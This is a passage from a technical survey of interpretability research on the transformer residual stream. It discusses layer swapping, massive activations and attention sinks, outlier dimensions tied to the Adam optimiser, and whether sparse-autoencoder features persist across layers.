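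A second test helps separate the two cases. Garcia copied one layer's weights over its neighbour's, so that the same layer ran twice and the other not at all. If both layers perform the same revising step, this should do little harm. Garcia measured the harm using KL divergence, the distance between two sets of probabilities, in nats. Copying was usually harmless in Llama 3.1 8B, where 27 of 31 adjacent pairs scored below 0.05. In Qwen3-8B, every pair scored at least 0.10 in the worse of the two copying directions.

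In Llama, copying between layers 11 and 12 changed the output by at most 0.005 nats on average, while deleting layer 11 raised perplexity by 9.2%, or about 0.09 nats per token. Layer 11 therefore does something useful, but layer 12 can do nearly the same thing. In Qwen, deleting layer 17 did only about 0.025 nats of damage, less than copying between any two neighbouring layers, so a wrong layer there seems to be worse than no layer. The copying and deletion tests used different text samples, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that repeated revision describes some stretches of some models well and others badly.

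Similarity between neighbouring layers may not extend to more distant ones. When Sun, Pickett and colleagues replaced the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of the central one, performance soon fell to chance. This was the most damaging change they tried, much worse than skipping the layers.

Lad and colleagues also looked at what swapped layers wrote in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Layers generally wrote much the same content after the move. But in roughly the first half of the network, an MLP moved one place earlier wrote something closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. That is good evidence for revision, because the MLP's output depended on the state it received. In the second half, MLPs kept producing their usual outputs, which had little in common with their neighbours'. Those layers appear to add separate contributions instead.

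### Running layers twice

If layers revise the stream, we should also expect a second pass through the same layers to help sometimes. If they stored features instead, a second pass would only double each feature, unless the layer could detect that the feature was already there.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that running layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B twice, without retraining, raised its accuracy on questions from six subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The choice of layers mattered, and mixing layers from before and after layer 6 made accuracy collapse. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also repeats a block of layers, but keeps the stream close to its normal path. It interprets its results as extra refinement of the prediction.

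However, a higher score does not necessarily show that the model's guess improved. When Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of five layers in the second half of their models, the output probabilities became more concentrated, and some benchmark scores rose when the repeated block came about 80% to 90% of the way through the model. The second pass through the block may mainly have increased the model's confidence in an answer it had already reached.

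### The stream as a moving state

Neuroscientists often study a population of neurons by following its joint activity as a path through space. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did the same for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded all 4,096 coordinates at the last token, before each of the 64 sublayers.

Individual coordinates were continuous from one sublayer to the next. Across the passages, the correlation between a coordinate's values at neighbouring sublayers was typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth. Coordinates also grew in size and tended to keep their sign. The stream's change at each step grew towards the end of the network, most sharply in the last third.

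Fernando and Guitchounts found this continuity surprising, since no coordinate of the stream has a special status. But addition carries every direction forward, special or not. Suppose that each write to a coordinate is unrelated to the value already there and has r times its standard deviation. The correlation between the coordinate's values n sublayers apart is then

$$\rho_n = (1 + r^2)^{-n/2}.$$

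With r = 0.3, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.96. The correlation falls to 0.65 after 10 sublayers and to 0.07 after 63. Neighbouring values can therefore be highly correlated whether the stream loses almost all of its early content by the end or keeps all of it. Correlations between distant layers would be more informative, but individual features could still be lost while the average over many texts stays stable.

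The study's most striking pattern has a similar problem. Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change, and the path made 10.74 full rotations on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. But any fluctuating quantity tends to circle in such a plot, because its value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative. Shuffling the layers breaks this link between value and rate of change. The rotations are also a property of the plot and do not show that any feature's direction turns within the stream.

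Their perturbation experiment tests the third view more directly. Using one short prompt, they moved the stream to various points on the plane of its two main directions of variation and followed it through the next 12 sublayers. Streams moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return to the normal path, while those moved at layer 0 or 31 often ended far from it. The return to the normal path looks like the self-correction in the earlier example, where a faulty score drifted back towards 10.

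But the plane was fitted to all layers together, so it probably captures mainly the changes across layers that all texts share. Layers that write some of the same content for every input would push any displaced stream back towards the common path, even if the stream had lost all information specific to the sentence. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

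Later papers make it harder to treat the network as a system settling into a stable state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes that every layer has its own weights, so the rule that updates the stream changes at each step, whereas an attractor is ordinarily defined for a fixed rule. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds that reasoning trajectories oscillate instead of flowing smoothly towards an attractor. This fits the finding by Patrawala and colleagues that adjacent layers tend to write updates that oppose each other. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) studies mistakes using both the stream's movement between layers and its position at selected depths, and shows that movement alone does not determine the computation.

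### What revision leaves unexplained

The ordered arithmetic in Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 is the hardest result for this view to explain. When 63 replaced 42, later layers calculated with the new number. If 21 and 42 were early estimates of the answer, which later layers revise to 49, those layers should have moved the altered value back towards 49.

The first half of the network is also a problem for this view. Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. The probes became more accurate up to the middle layers, while the next-token predictions that the logit lens read from the stream remained very uncertain. The models seemed to build up information about meaning well before their predictions improved. Probes and the logit lens have known weaknesses, so this evidence is weaker than the arithmetic swap, but it agrees with the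 finding in image networks that early blocks build representations and later blocks refine them.

The revision view also gives no particular reason why mathematical tasks should depend so heavily on the order of layers. When one layer calculates a sum and another doubles it, the second needs the first's output, which it doesn't have if both run on the same input.

A defender could reply that the layers revise intermediate values as well as the guess. The view would then cover the arithmetic, but it would no longer differ from the claim that the stream holds working results. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes iterative inference and specialised circuits as compatible hypotheses, and a network could easily contain both. This view disagrees with the other two about how much each layer's writes need to persist.

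### What the view predicts

If revision is the main process, a feature found in one layer should often have a match in the next layer but rarely in a layer ten or twenty later. Large features should last about as long as small ones, because a large write would be a large correction to the guess, which the next correction could reverse.

Under this view, features that persist across layers should gradually change direction, so the cosine between matched directions should fall as the layers get further apart. A shared store needs more stable directions, because a late layer has to read an item along the direction in which an early layer wrote it. Rotation alone would not rule out a shared store, though. Lens vectors also rotate within the J-space, and a steady rotation could preserve an item if later layers' reading directions rotated with it.

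The clearest way to distinguish this view from the memory view is to test whether late layers read early writes directly. Researchers could subtract an early write from the input of one much later layer and leave it in place for every layer in between. If the late layer still reads that write directly, its output should change in a way that matches the missing content. If the intervening layers have already absorbed the write into a revised state, the subtraction should have no more effect than removing an equally large piece of ordinary stream content. Small errors introduced early should also shrink with depth if the network is revising a guess, but persist until a later layer uses them if the stream is a store.

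## Fourth view: the largest activations regulate the network and carry little content

In many models, the largest and longest-lasting components of the residual stream have nearly the same value regardless of the input. According to the fourth view, these components are fixed offsets that regulate the network, so a "high-magnitude feature" often stores nothing about the input. Proponents of this view agree that large components persist, but argue that their size and persistence are not evidence of a memory.

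### A few enormous constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for values with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. They ran 100 passages of 4,096 tokens through several models and found such values in only a few coordinates and on a few tokens.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Largest value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
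| LLaMA2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | The first token | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

A passage in LLaMA2-7B therefore contains at most four massive activations, two on each of two tokens. They appear abruptly at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. In LLaMA2-13B they appear at layer 4. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to a single layer, after which their direction stays stable.

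Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the largest activations do by changing them only at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the forward pass run normally. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
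| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. So the models depend heavily on the massive activations being present, but make almost no use of how those activations differ between texts. The invented feature A showed the same pattern.

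The values vary somewhat. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. A standard deviation of 141 is very large compared with an ordinary coordinate, so even variance explained could make the first coordinate look informative. But both deviations are about 5.5% of the average's magnitude, as they would be if the two values grew and shrank in proportion. Normalisation removes such a change because the ratio between the coordinates stays the same.

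### From one large write to an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these values arise and what follows from them, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. The process starts with one or two early MLPs. Because gated MLPs multiply two readings of the stream, their output can grow with the square of the input. For the few coordinates that become massive, the output is approximately

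$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2(s, h),$$

where h is the normalised stream with d coordinates, s is a direction of length one, and λ_k is a large constant for coordinate k. A token whose stream has a cosine of 0.9 with s gets a write 324 times as large as a token with a cosine of 0.05. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which is why they become massive together and in fixed proportions.

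The first token lines up with s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Each attention head puts all its weight on that token, so attention applies the same linear map in every text and turns the stream towards s. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when they came first. Something similar happens with full stops and line breaks, which attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

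Normalisation then gives the next sublayer almost the same vector for each of these tokens. With values of 2,557 and −1,507, the stream has a length of about 2,968. In LLaMA2-7B, where d is 4,096, normalisation multiplies every coordinate by 64/2,968. The two massive values become about 55 and −32, while an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.004. A massive activation therefore carries no content itself and makes the rest of the stream at that position very hard to read.

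Attention heads use this sameness. A head's attention to each available token depends on how well the current token's query vector matches that token's key vector. Since the massive tokens have nearly identical keys in every text, a head can learn queries that match them by default. These tokens then become attention sinks, which receive much of the attention regardless of their meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its stream vector is very long. A head that attends to it therefore adds very little to the current token's stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B this small addition is nearly the same at every position.

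Heads need such a default because the softmax function forces their attention weights to sum to one. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this explanation by adding one to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If three irrelevant tokens each score −4, ordinary softmax still gives each a third of the attention, while the altered version gives all three together about 5%. In a small GPT-2 model, the change cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%. The first token is normally the sink because every later token can attend to it. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens attend to one another, the fifth became the sink instead.

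Near the end of the network, one or a few sublayers cancel the large activations by writing values of the same size with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, sublayer 4 of 64 writes the large values and sublayer 62 cancels them. In Qwen3-8B, sublayer 14 of 72 writes them, and sublayers 70 and 72 remove them. The sublayers in between typically add amounts to these coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times smaller. The first view predicts that components delete content after its last use. This cancellation is a clear case of deletion in large models, although the late layers are deleting a constant.

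### Why the middle layers look compressed

One enormous vector can also distort measurements of the whole network. Researchers had noticed "compression valleys", middle layers where the streams of all the tokens in a text seem to collapse onto very few directions. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that massive activations make this unavoidable. Put the streams of all the tokens in a matrix, one per row. Let M be the squared length of the first token's stream and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The largest singular value σ₁, whose square is the total squared length along the matrix's main direction, satisfies

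$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the other streams line up with the first. If the first stream is 1,000 times as long as each of 999 others, M is 1,000,000 and R is 999. At least 99.9% of the total squared length then lies along one direction, however varied the other 999 streams are.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the link in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP wrote to the first token. The entropy of the matrix, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks also disappeared.

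The researchers propose that models mix information between tokens in the early layers, compress it in the middle and refine it at the end. The experiment supports the claim that attention really changes, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary tokens lose information. Classifiers trained on the streams did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where the matrix looked most compressed. The researchers interpret this as a benefit of compression. It also fits a simpler explanation, that one token dominates the measure of compression while the others still hold plenty of usable information.

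Unlike Sun, Canziani and colleagues, they found that in the last layers the first token's stream levelled off or shrank while the other tokens' streams grew, so models tended to even out the streams' lengths without fully removing the large one.

### Outlier dimensions

Massive activations occur on very few tokens, while outlier dimensions are coordinates that are unusually large on most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was a coordinate with massive activations. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), however, reports that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B is both, with a massive activation on the first token and large values on most others.

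Outlier dimensions are puzzling because no single coordinate of the residual stream should be special. A feature of length L in a random direction would contribute only about L/√d to each of the d coordinates. If single coordinates stand out, something must favour them, and researchers then say that the stream has a privileged basis.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions. They also measured kurtosis, which shows how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers:

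$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{mean of } (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\text{mean of } (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

A vector in a random direction should have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the model's residual streams was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

The researchers first replaced the model's normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. They then rotated the trained model's weights, which barely changed its predictions, so the model was not relying on particular coordinates to avoid rounding errors. Finally, they trained new models with fixed rotations between the stream and the sublayers. These models performed as well as the original, but their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. The outliers reappeared in the coordinates the sublayers used for their own calculations when all sublayers shared one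 rotation, but almost vanished when every read and write operation had a different one.

A network can therefore do without outlier coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally blamed Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights in training. Adam changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. Because Adam rescales each weight separately, its updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

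Kaul and colleagues later tested this in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 3.2 with plain gradient descent, which makes no such adjustment but trained the model much less well. They then built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients, applies Adam's calculation and rotates the result back. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 and perplexity was 26.8, about the same as the 26.6 with Adam.

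The optimiser is only part of the cause. These models also used softmax-1 and a normalisation with a single learned scale. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 323 when the model used ordinary softmax and 381 when it used a separate learned scale for each coordinate. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising ε, which weakens Adam's separate adjustments, reduces outliers. *S2D* (2026) calls the outliers' extreme size a preventable artefact of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, Muon. That model tolerated compression to 4-bit numbers much better than one trained with Adam, but the survey cautions that its designers had also changed the architecture.

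Kurtosis measures only whether large values line up with coordinates. A large constant spread evenly over all 1,280 coordinates could have low kurtosis and still interfere with other features. So the optimiser may explain why the offsets fall on single coordinates, but not why the network has them.

### Models without massive activations

If massive activations only supply a constant, a model given that constant in another form should not develop them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which every token could attend to. This model did not develop massive activations, and it performed as well as the ordinary version.

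Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried many other changes to a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained most versions, including all those below, on 100 billion tokens, and the rest on up to 200 billion.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh, a function applied to each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
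| Add a gate to each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Train only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but neither requires the other. With DynamicTanh, sinks became more common while the largest activation fell by 96%. Training only on later positions made sinks rare and the largest activation ten times larger. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, but a model can also have them when sinks are rare.

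The most widely tested replacement is gated attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to each head. The gate reads the current token's residual stream and can shrink the head's output towards zero, so a head with nothing useful to add no longer needs a sink. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, and the MMLU score rose from 58.8 to 60.8. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model with its context extended to 128,000 tokens, the score on a long-text benchmark was 58.8 with gates and 31.7 without.

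The safer conclusion from these gains is that a model can lose its massive activations and perform at least as well. The gains do not show that massive activations hurt performance, because the gate also makes each head's calculation more expressive. A version of the gate that could not close fully still improved perplexity to 5.90 while leaving the largest activation at 892.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues found no massive activations in Qwen3-Next, which has gated attention, or in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, which has a learned sink. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next was 38.5. Both models still had some coordinates that were larger than the rest on nearly every token. Gates and learned sinks therefore seem to remove the need for massive activations but not for these consistently large coordinates.

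### A constant can still help a memory

A defender of the memory view can reply that a working memory needs stored items and also some control over what enters it and how strongly its contents affect later processes. A constant activation could provide both kinds of control, on this view.

Attention sinks may protect the residual stream from unwanted writes. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent "over-mixing", in which repeated attention blends the tokens' representations together. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that sinks and massive activations jointly prevent excessive mixing. A head with nothing relevant to attend to can attend to the sink and leave the current token's stream almost unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sink strength in the middle and late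 layers varied with the prompt, so how much heads use the sink depends on the input. But the information that determines this is in the current token's stream, while the sink provides the same option every time.

Outlier dimensions may help by controlling scale. Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose that a large coordinate makes the residual stream vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other coordinates. In one of their models, the outlier coordinate's learned weight after normalisation was as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most coordinates, which almost removes the outlier from the sublayer's input.

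They leave open why this rescaling is useful, but the arithmetic suggests one possibility. If the varying content of a stream has length r and a constant at right angles to it has length c, a feature of length f has a share of

$$\text{share} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{r^2 + c^2}}.$$

Without a constant, a feature of length 5 falls from a share of 0.50 to 0.25 when the total content grows from 10 to 20. With a constant of 100, its share falls only from 0.050 to 0.049. The constant makes the share smaller, but later layers can compensate with larger weights, and new writes hardly change the share. A constant could therefore keep the reading scale steady for everything else in the residual stream.

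The experiments give this reply some support. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models with a cap on every activation. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970, and a cap of 100 made training fail. With gated attention, training succeeded even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. Adding a gate after each normalisation to a model with gated attention cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss. These results suggest that the network needs a way to rescale its contents, and that large constants are one way to do this.

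The evidence on removing normalisation conflicts. Replacing it with DynamicTanh did not hurt performance in tests by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, but in tests by Qiu, Huang and colleagues it raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, even at the best learning rate they tried. The studies used different model sizes and training settings, and it is unclear which difference matters.

Even if the reply is right, anyone who gives it accepts the fourth view's main point. The constants are not items in the memory, and a gate or a learned parameter can do their job without holding anything from the text. Their persistence is therefore no evidence that the network retains content. The defender can still claim that ordinary features persist and that large ones matter more, but must show this with the constants excluded.

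### What the view predicts

On this view, subtracting the average stream should remove most of the apparent link between a feature's size and its persistence. First tokens, punctuation and ordinary tokens each need their own average, because a single average for all positions would leave much of a massive activation in place. If large features still outlast small ones after this correction, the fourth view does not explain why.

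Swapping massive activations between two unrelated texts should barely change either output, if the activations come from the same kind of token and the same layer. This is likely because mean ablation, which replaces the activations with their average values, works well. A very large, lasting component would count against the view if its value differed between texts and swapping it changed the answer to fit the other text.

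If this view is right, models trained with gates or learned sinks should keep information about the input for as many layers as ordinary models do, and should be as good at problems with several unstated steps. If they lost the information sooner or solved fewer of these problems, the large constant activations would be contributing more to the memory than gates or learned sinks can. Good perplexity alone isn't enough to test this, because most next-token predictions may not require the model to hold an intermediate result.

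## Do features keep their direction and stay active across layers?

The four views disagree first about persistence. If the residual stream is a shared store, features must keep the same direction for many layers, whereas if layers revise its contents, features should change direction or be replaced after a few. The evidence looks contradictory, partly because researchers use "persistence" for three different things. Some measure whether the direction for a property is the same in layer 20 as in layer 10. Others measure whether a feature active on a token in layer 10 is still active on that token in layer 20. A few test whether the model would respond to a vector the same way at layer 20 as at layer 10.

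A feature can keep its direction across layers without staying active in all of them. For example, a model could use one direction for "French" at every layer but activate it at only three layers on any given token.

### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one sparse autoencoder on residual stream vectors from all layers of a model. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a feature has the same direction in every layer by construction, and only its activity can differ. They worked mainly with Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and allowed 32 active features per vector. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

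Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one, and the layer varied between tokens and prompts. To put a number on this, Lawson and colleagues treated the layer at which a feature is active as a random quantity L, weighting each layer by the feature's strength there. They then compared two variances:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid \text{feature, token})]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid \text{feature})]}.$$

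The ratio is a feature's spread across layers on one token divided by its spread when all tokens are pooled. It was roughly 1% to 10%. It would be about 59% in a 24-layer model where every feature switched on at a random layer and stayed on to the end.

A ratio of a few per cent can reflect activity in more than one layer, because variance grows with the square of a run's length and short runs therefore add little to it. The pooled variance was between 54% and 88% of the total over all features. If 70% is typical and activity is spread evenly over 24 layers, a ratio of 1% to 10% corresponds to runs of about two to six layers. This is an average, and it could combine many features that are active in one layer with a few that last much longer.

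On this evidence, the models use the same directions in many layers, but each direction is active only briefly on any given token. This counts against the simple form of the first view. It is consistent with the second view's short-lived intermediate results and with revision.

The design probably underestimates persistence, though. Lawson and colleagues rescaled every vector to a standard size and kept only its 32 strongest features. As the stream grows, a feature with a constant magnitude makes up a smaller share of the rescaled vector, so it can drop out of the top 32 even though it is still in the stream at its original magnitude. The dictionary also left about 10% of the variance in the Pythia models unexplained. Replacing the real activations with its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.40 to 0.57, so the dictionary was missing content that the models use.

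A feature might also seem to switch off because its direction rotates from layer to layer. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues first applied the tuned lens, which maps each layer's residual stream approximately into the final layer's basis. On single prompts, features then stayed active only modestly longer across layers. The ratio rose partly because its denominator, the pooled variance, fell to between 37% and 41% of the total. The rotation that the tuned lens can correct therefore seems to explain only a little of why features are active so briefly.

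### Matching one layer's dictionary to the next

Matching separate dictionaries can measure how far a feature's direction turns between layers, which a shared dictionary cannot do. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched published dictionaries for the 26 layers of Gemma 2. Their method, which needs no text, looks for the one-to-one pairing of features that minimizes the total squared distance between paired dictionary vectors.

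Before matching, they multiply each feature's vector by its threshold θ, the activation above which the feature counts as active. Thresholds rise with depth along with the length of the stream, so this step puts each vector on the scale at which the feature occurs. For two features with unit directions φ and ψ, the squared distance becomes

$$\lVert \theta_\phi\,\phi - \theta_\psi\,\psi \rVert^2 = \theta_\phi^2 + \theta_\psi^2 - 2\,\theta_\phi\theta_\psi\cos(\phi,\psi).$$

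The distance now depends on both direction and size. Two features with identical directions and thresholds of 2 and 3 are at a squared distance of 1. Two features at right angles, each with a threshold of 0.5, count as closer, at a squared distance of 0.5. Distances for one pair of layers therefore cannot be compared with those for another, as Balagansky and colleagues also warn.

Including the thresholds still improved the matches. Paired features were active together more often, and a language model comparing their written descriptions more often judged that they meant the same thing. This hints that features tend to keep their relative size from one layer to the next, which would support the first view, but the study did not test this directly.

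The language model made about 1,600 comparisons along 100 chains of features, each spanning 16 layers. It classified almost no pairs as having the same meaning in the first layers, and the number began to rise after layer 10. The rate at which paired features were active together changed similarly across layers but stayed above zero in the early ones. Balagansky and colleagues conclude that features persist over several layers later in the network.

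They are more cautious about the early layers. The dictionaries for those layers differ widely in how many features can be active at once, which would disrupt the pairing even if the stream's contents were stable. Early features may also respond to several unrelated things, so a short description describes them poorly. And one-to-one pairing matches every feature to another, even when no real match exists.

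To match features between distant layers, Balagansky and colleagues chain together the matches between neighbouring layers, and they expect the result to get worse with distance. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) also follows features from layer to layer and uses the connections to steer a model's output. A feature's direction can change a lot over such a chain even when each match is close. If each match has a cosine of 0.95 and every turn is in a new direction, the cosine between the two ends is 0.60 after ten matches and 0.36 after twenty. After ten matches, the feature has turned by more than 50 degrees, which is enough to weaken the signal to any component that reads a fixed direction.

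### Crosscoders

Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, need no matching. They compute one set of feature strengths z from several layers and use it to reconstruct each of them:

$$z = S\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l E_l^{\top} x_l + b\Big)\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = D_l z + b_l.$$

E_l and D_l hold the feature's reading and writing directions at layer l, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and S keeps only the strongest features. A feature has one strength per token, shared by all layers. The lengths of its writing vectors set its profile over depth, so that profile is the same on every token. A crosscoder can therefore show how a feature's direction changes across layers, but it cannot show a feature switching off partway through one forward pass. Lawson and colleagues considered a design with this property and rejected it for that reason.

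Researchers had taken the lengths of the writing vectors as a sign that crosscoder features span many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, show that this is misleading. They trained crosscoders on eight middle-layer positions in each of four models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B, and measured each feature's spread as

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\sum_l c_l}{\max_l c_l}.$$

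The coherence is 1 if only one layer matters and 8 if all eight matter equally. The average was above 7 when c_l was defined as the length of the writing vector at layer l. It fell to about 2 when c_l was instead defined as the change in the feature's strength after deleting layer l from the crosscoder's input.

The low figure reflects the crosscoder more than the model. Suppose a digit is easy to recognise in all eight layers. The crosscoder can detect it from just one, and its training does not discourage it from ignoring the other seven. Demou and colleagues hid random layers during training, so a feature that the crosscoder detected from only one layer would often be missed. They also built all the layers' weights from a small set of shared components, which ties each feature's directions together across layers.

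Together, the changes roughly doubled the coherence and cut reconstruction error by 25% to 50%. If most of the content were confined to one or two layers, forcing the crosscoder to draw on more layers should have made reconstruction worse. The improvement is therefore fair evidence that the middle layers share more content than ordinary crosscoders suggest. But it is only evidence about what a decoder can recover using separate directions for each layer. A working memory that later components read along fixed directions would also need features to keep the same direction across layers.

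Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, build the connection between layers into the training itself. They train the features at each layer to predict the active features at the next layer, starting from the output and working backwards. To measure the connections, they use the matrix

$$M_l = W^{\text{enc}}_{l+1}\, W^{\text{dec}}_l,$$

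whose entries estimate how strongly each feature in one layer would activate each feature in the next. In eight models, each feature's connections were concentrated on fewer partners than with comparable methods. Since the training rewards predictable features, Kaneko and colleagues treat this as a check that the training worked and rely more on their interventions.

A feature can also predict a later feature without persisting. For example, a feature for "the question asks for France's capital" might reliably predict a feature for "Paris" one layer later, but the model would have used the first feature to produce the second rather than keeping it. A method that rewards prediction will find connections like this as well as features that persist, so telling them apart requires a separate comparison of directions or meanings.

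### Which features last

Averages over whole dictionaries may hide differences between kinds of feature. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as different capitalisations. Of the features in a dictionary, these come closest to recording which token the model has read. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of them were in layer 0, the first layer.

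Most features of every kind change abruptly just after that layer. The table gives the percentage of features with no match in the next layer, counting a cosine of at least 0.3 as a match. It also gives an alignment score, which compares the 50 main directions of the two layers' dictionaries and equals one if both sets span the same space.

| Step | GPT-2 Small, no match | GPT-2 Small, alignment | Gemma 2 2B, no match | Gemma 2 2B, alignment |
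|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 0.26 | 82.8% | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 0.95 | 51.9% | 0.36 |
| Average from layer 5 | – | 0.92 | – | 0.51 |

Two random sets of 50 directions would have an alignment of about 0.22 in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions and about 0.13 in Gemma's 2,304. The main directions of GPT-2 Small's first two dictionaries are therefore barely more aligned than chance. From the second dictionary on, the main directions stay almost fixed in GPT-2 Small but keep changing in Gemma.

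In Gemma's later layers, fewer than 5% of features lacked a match, but a match required a cosine of only 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. Almost every feature therefore had a neighbour within 73 degrees, which is much weaker than keeping its direction.

Single-token features were an exception to the early break. Their average persistence score was 10.7, compared with 4.0 for other features. These are Z-scores (standard deviations above a baseline), so they measure how clearly the features stand out from chance, not how many layers they last. The directions of single-token features also changed less from layer 1 to layer 2, by a factor of 1.42. Pairs with Z-scores above 50 had much more similar descriptions than other pairs, which suggests that the best matches preserve meaning as well as direction.

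The comparison is between single-token features and all features that did not qualify as single-token, including features for several related words. It therefore supports a narrower claim than "token identity lasts longer than context". The number of single-token features also depends heavily on the dictionary. Among dictionaries for models with eight to nine billion parameters, one family had 46 times as many single-token features as another, though the underlying models also differed.

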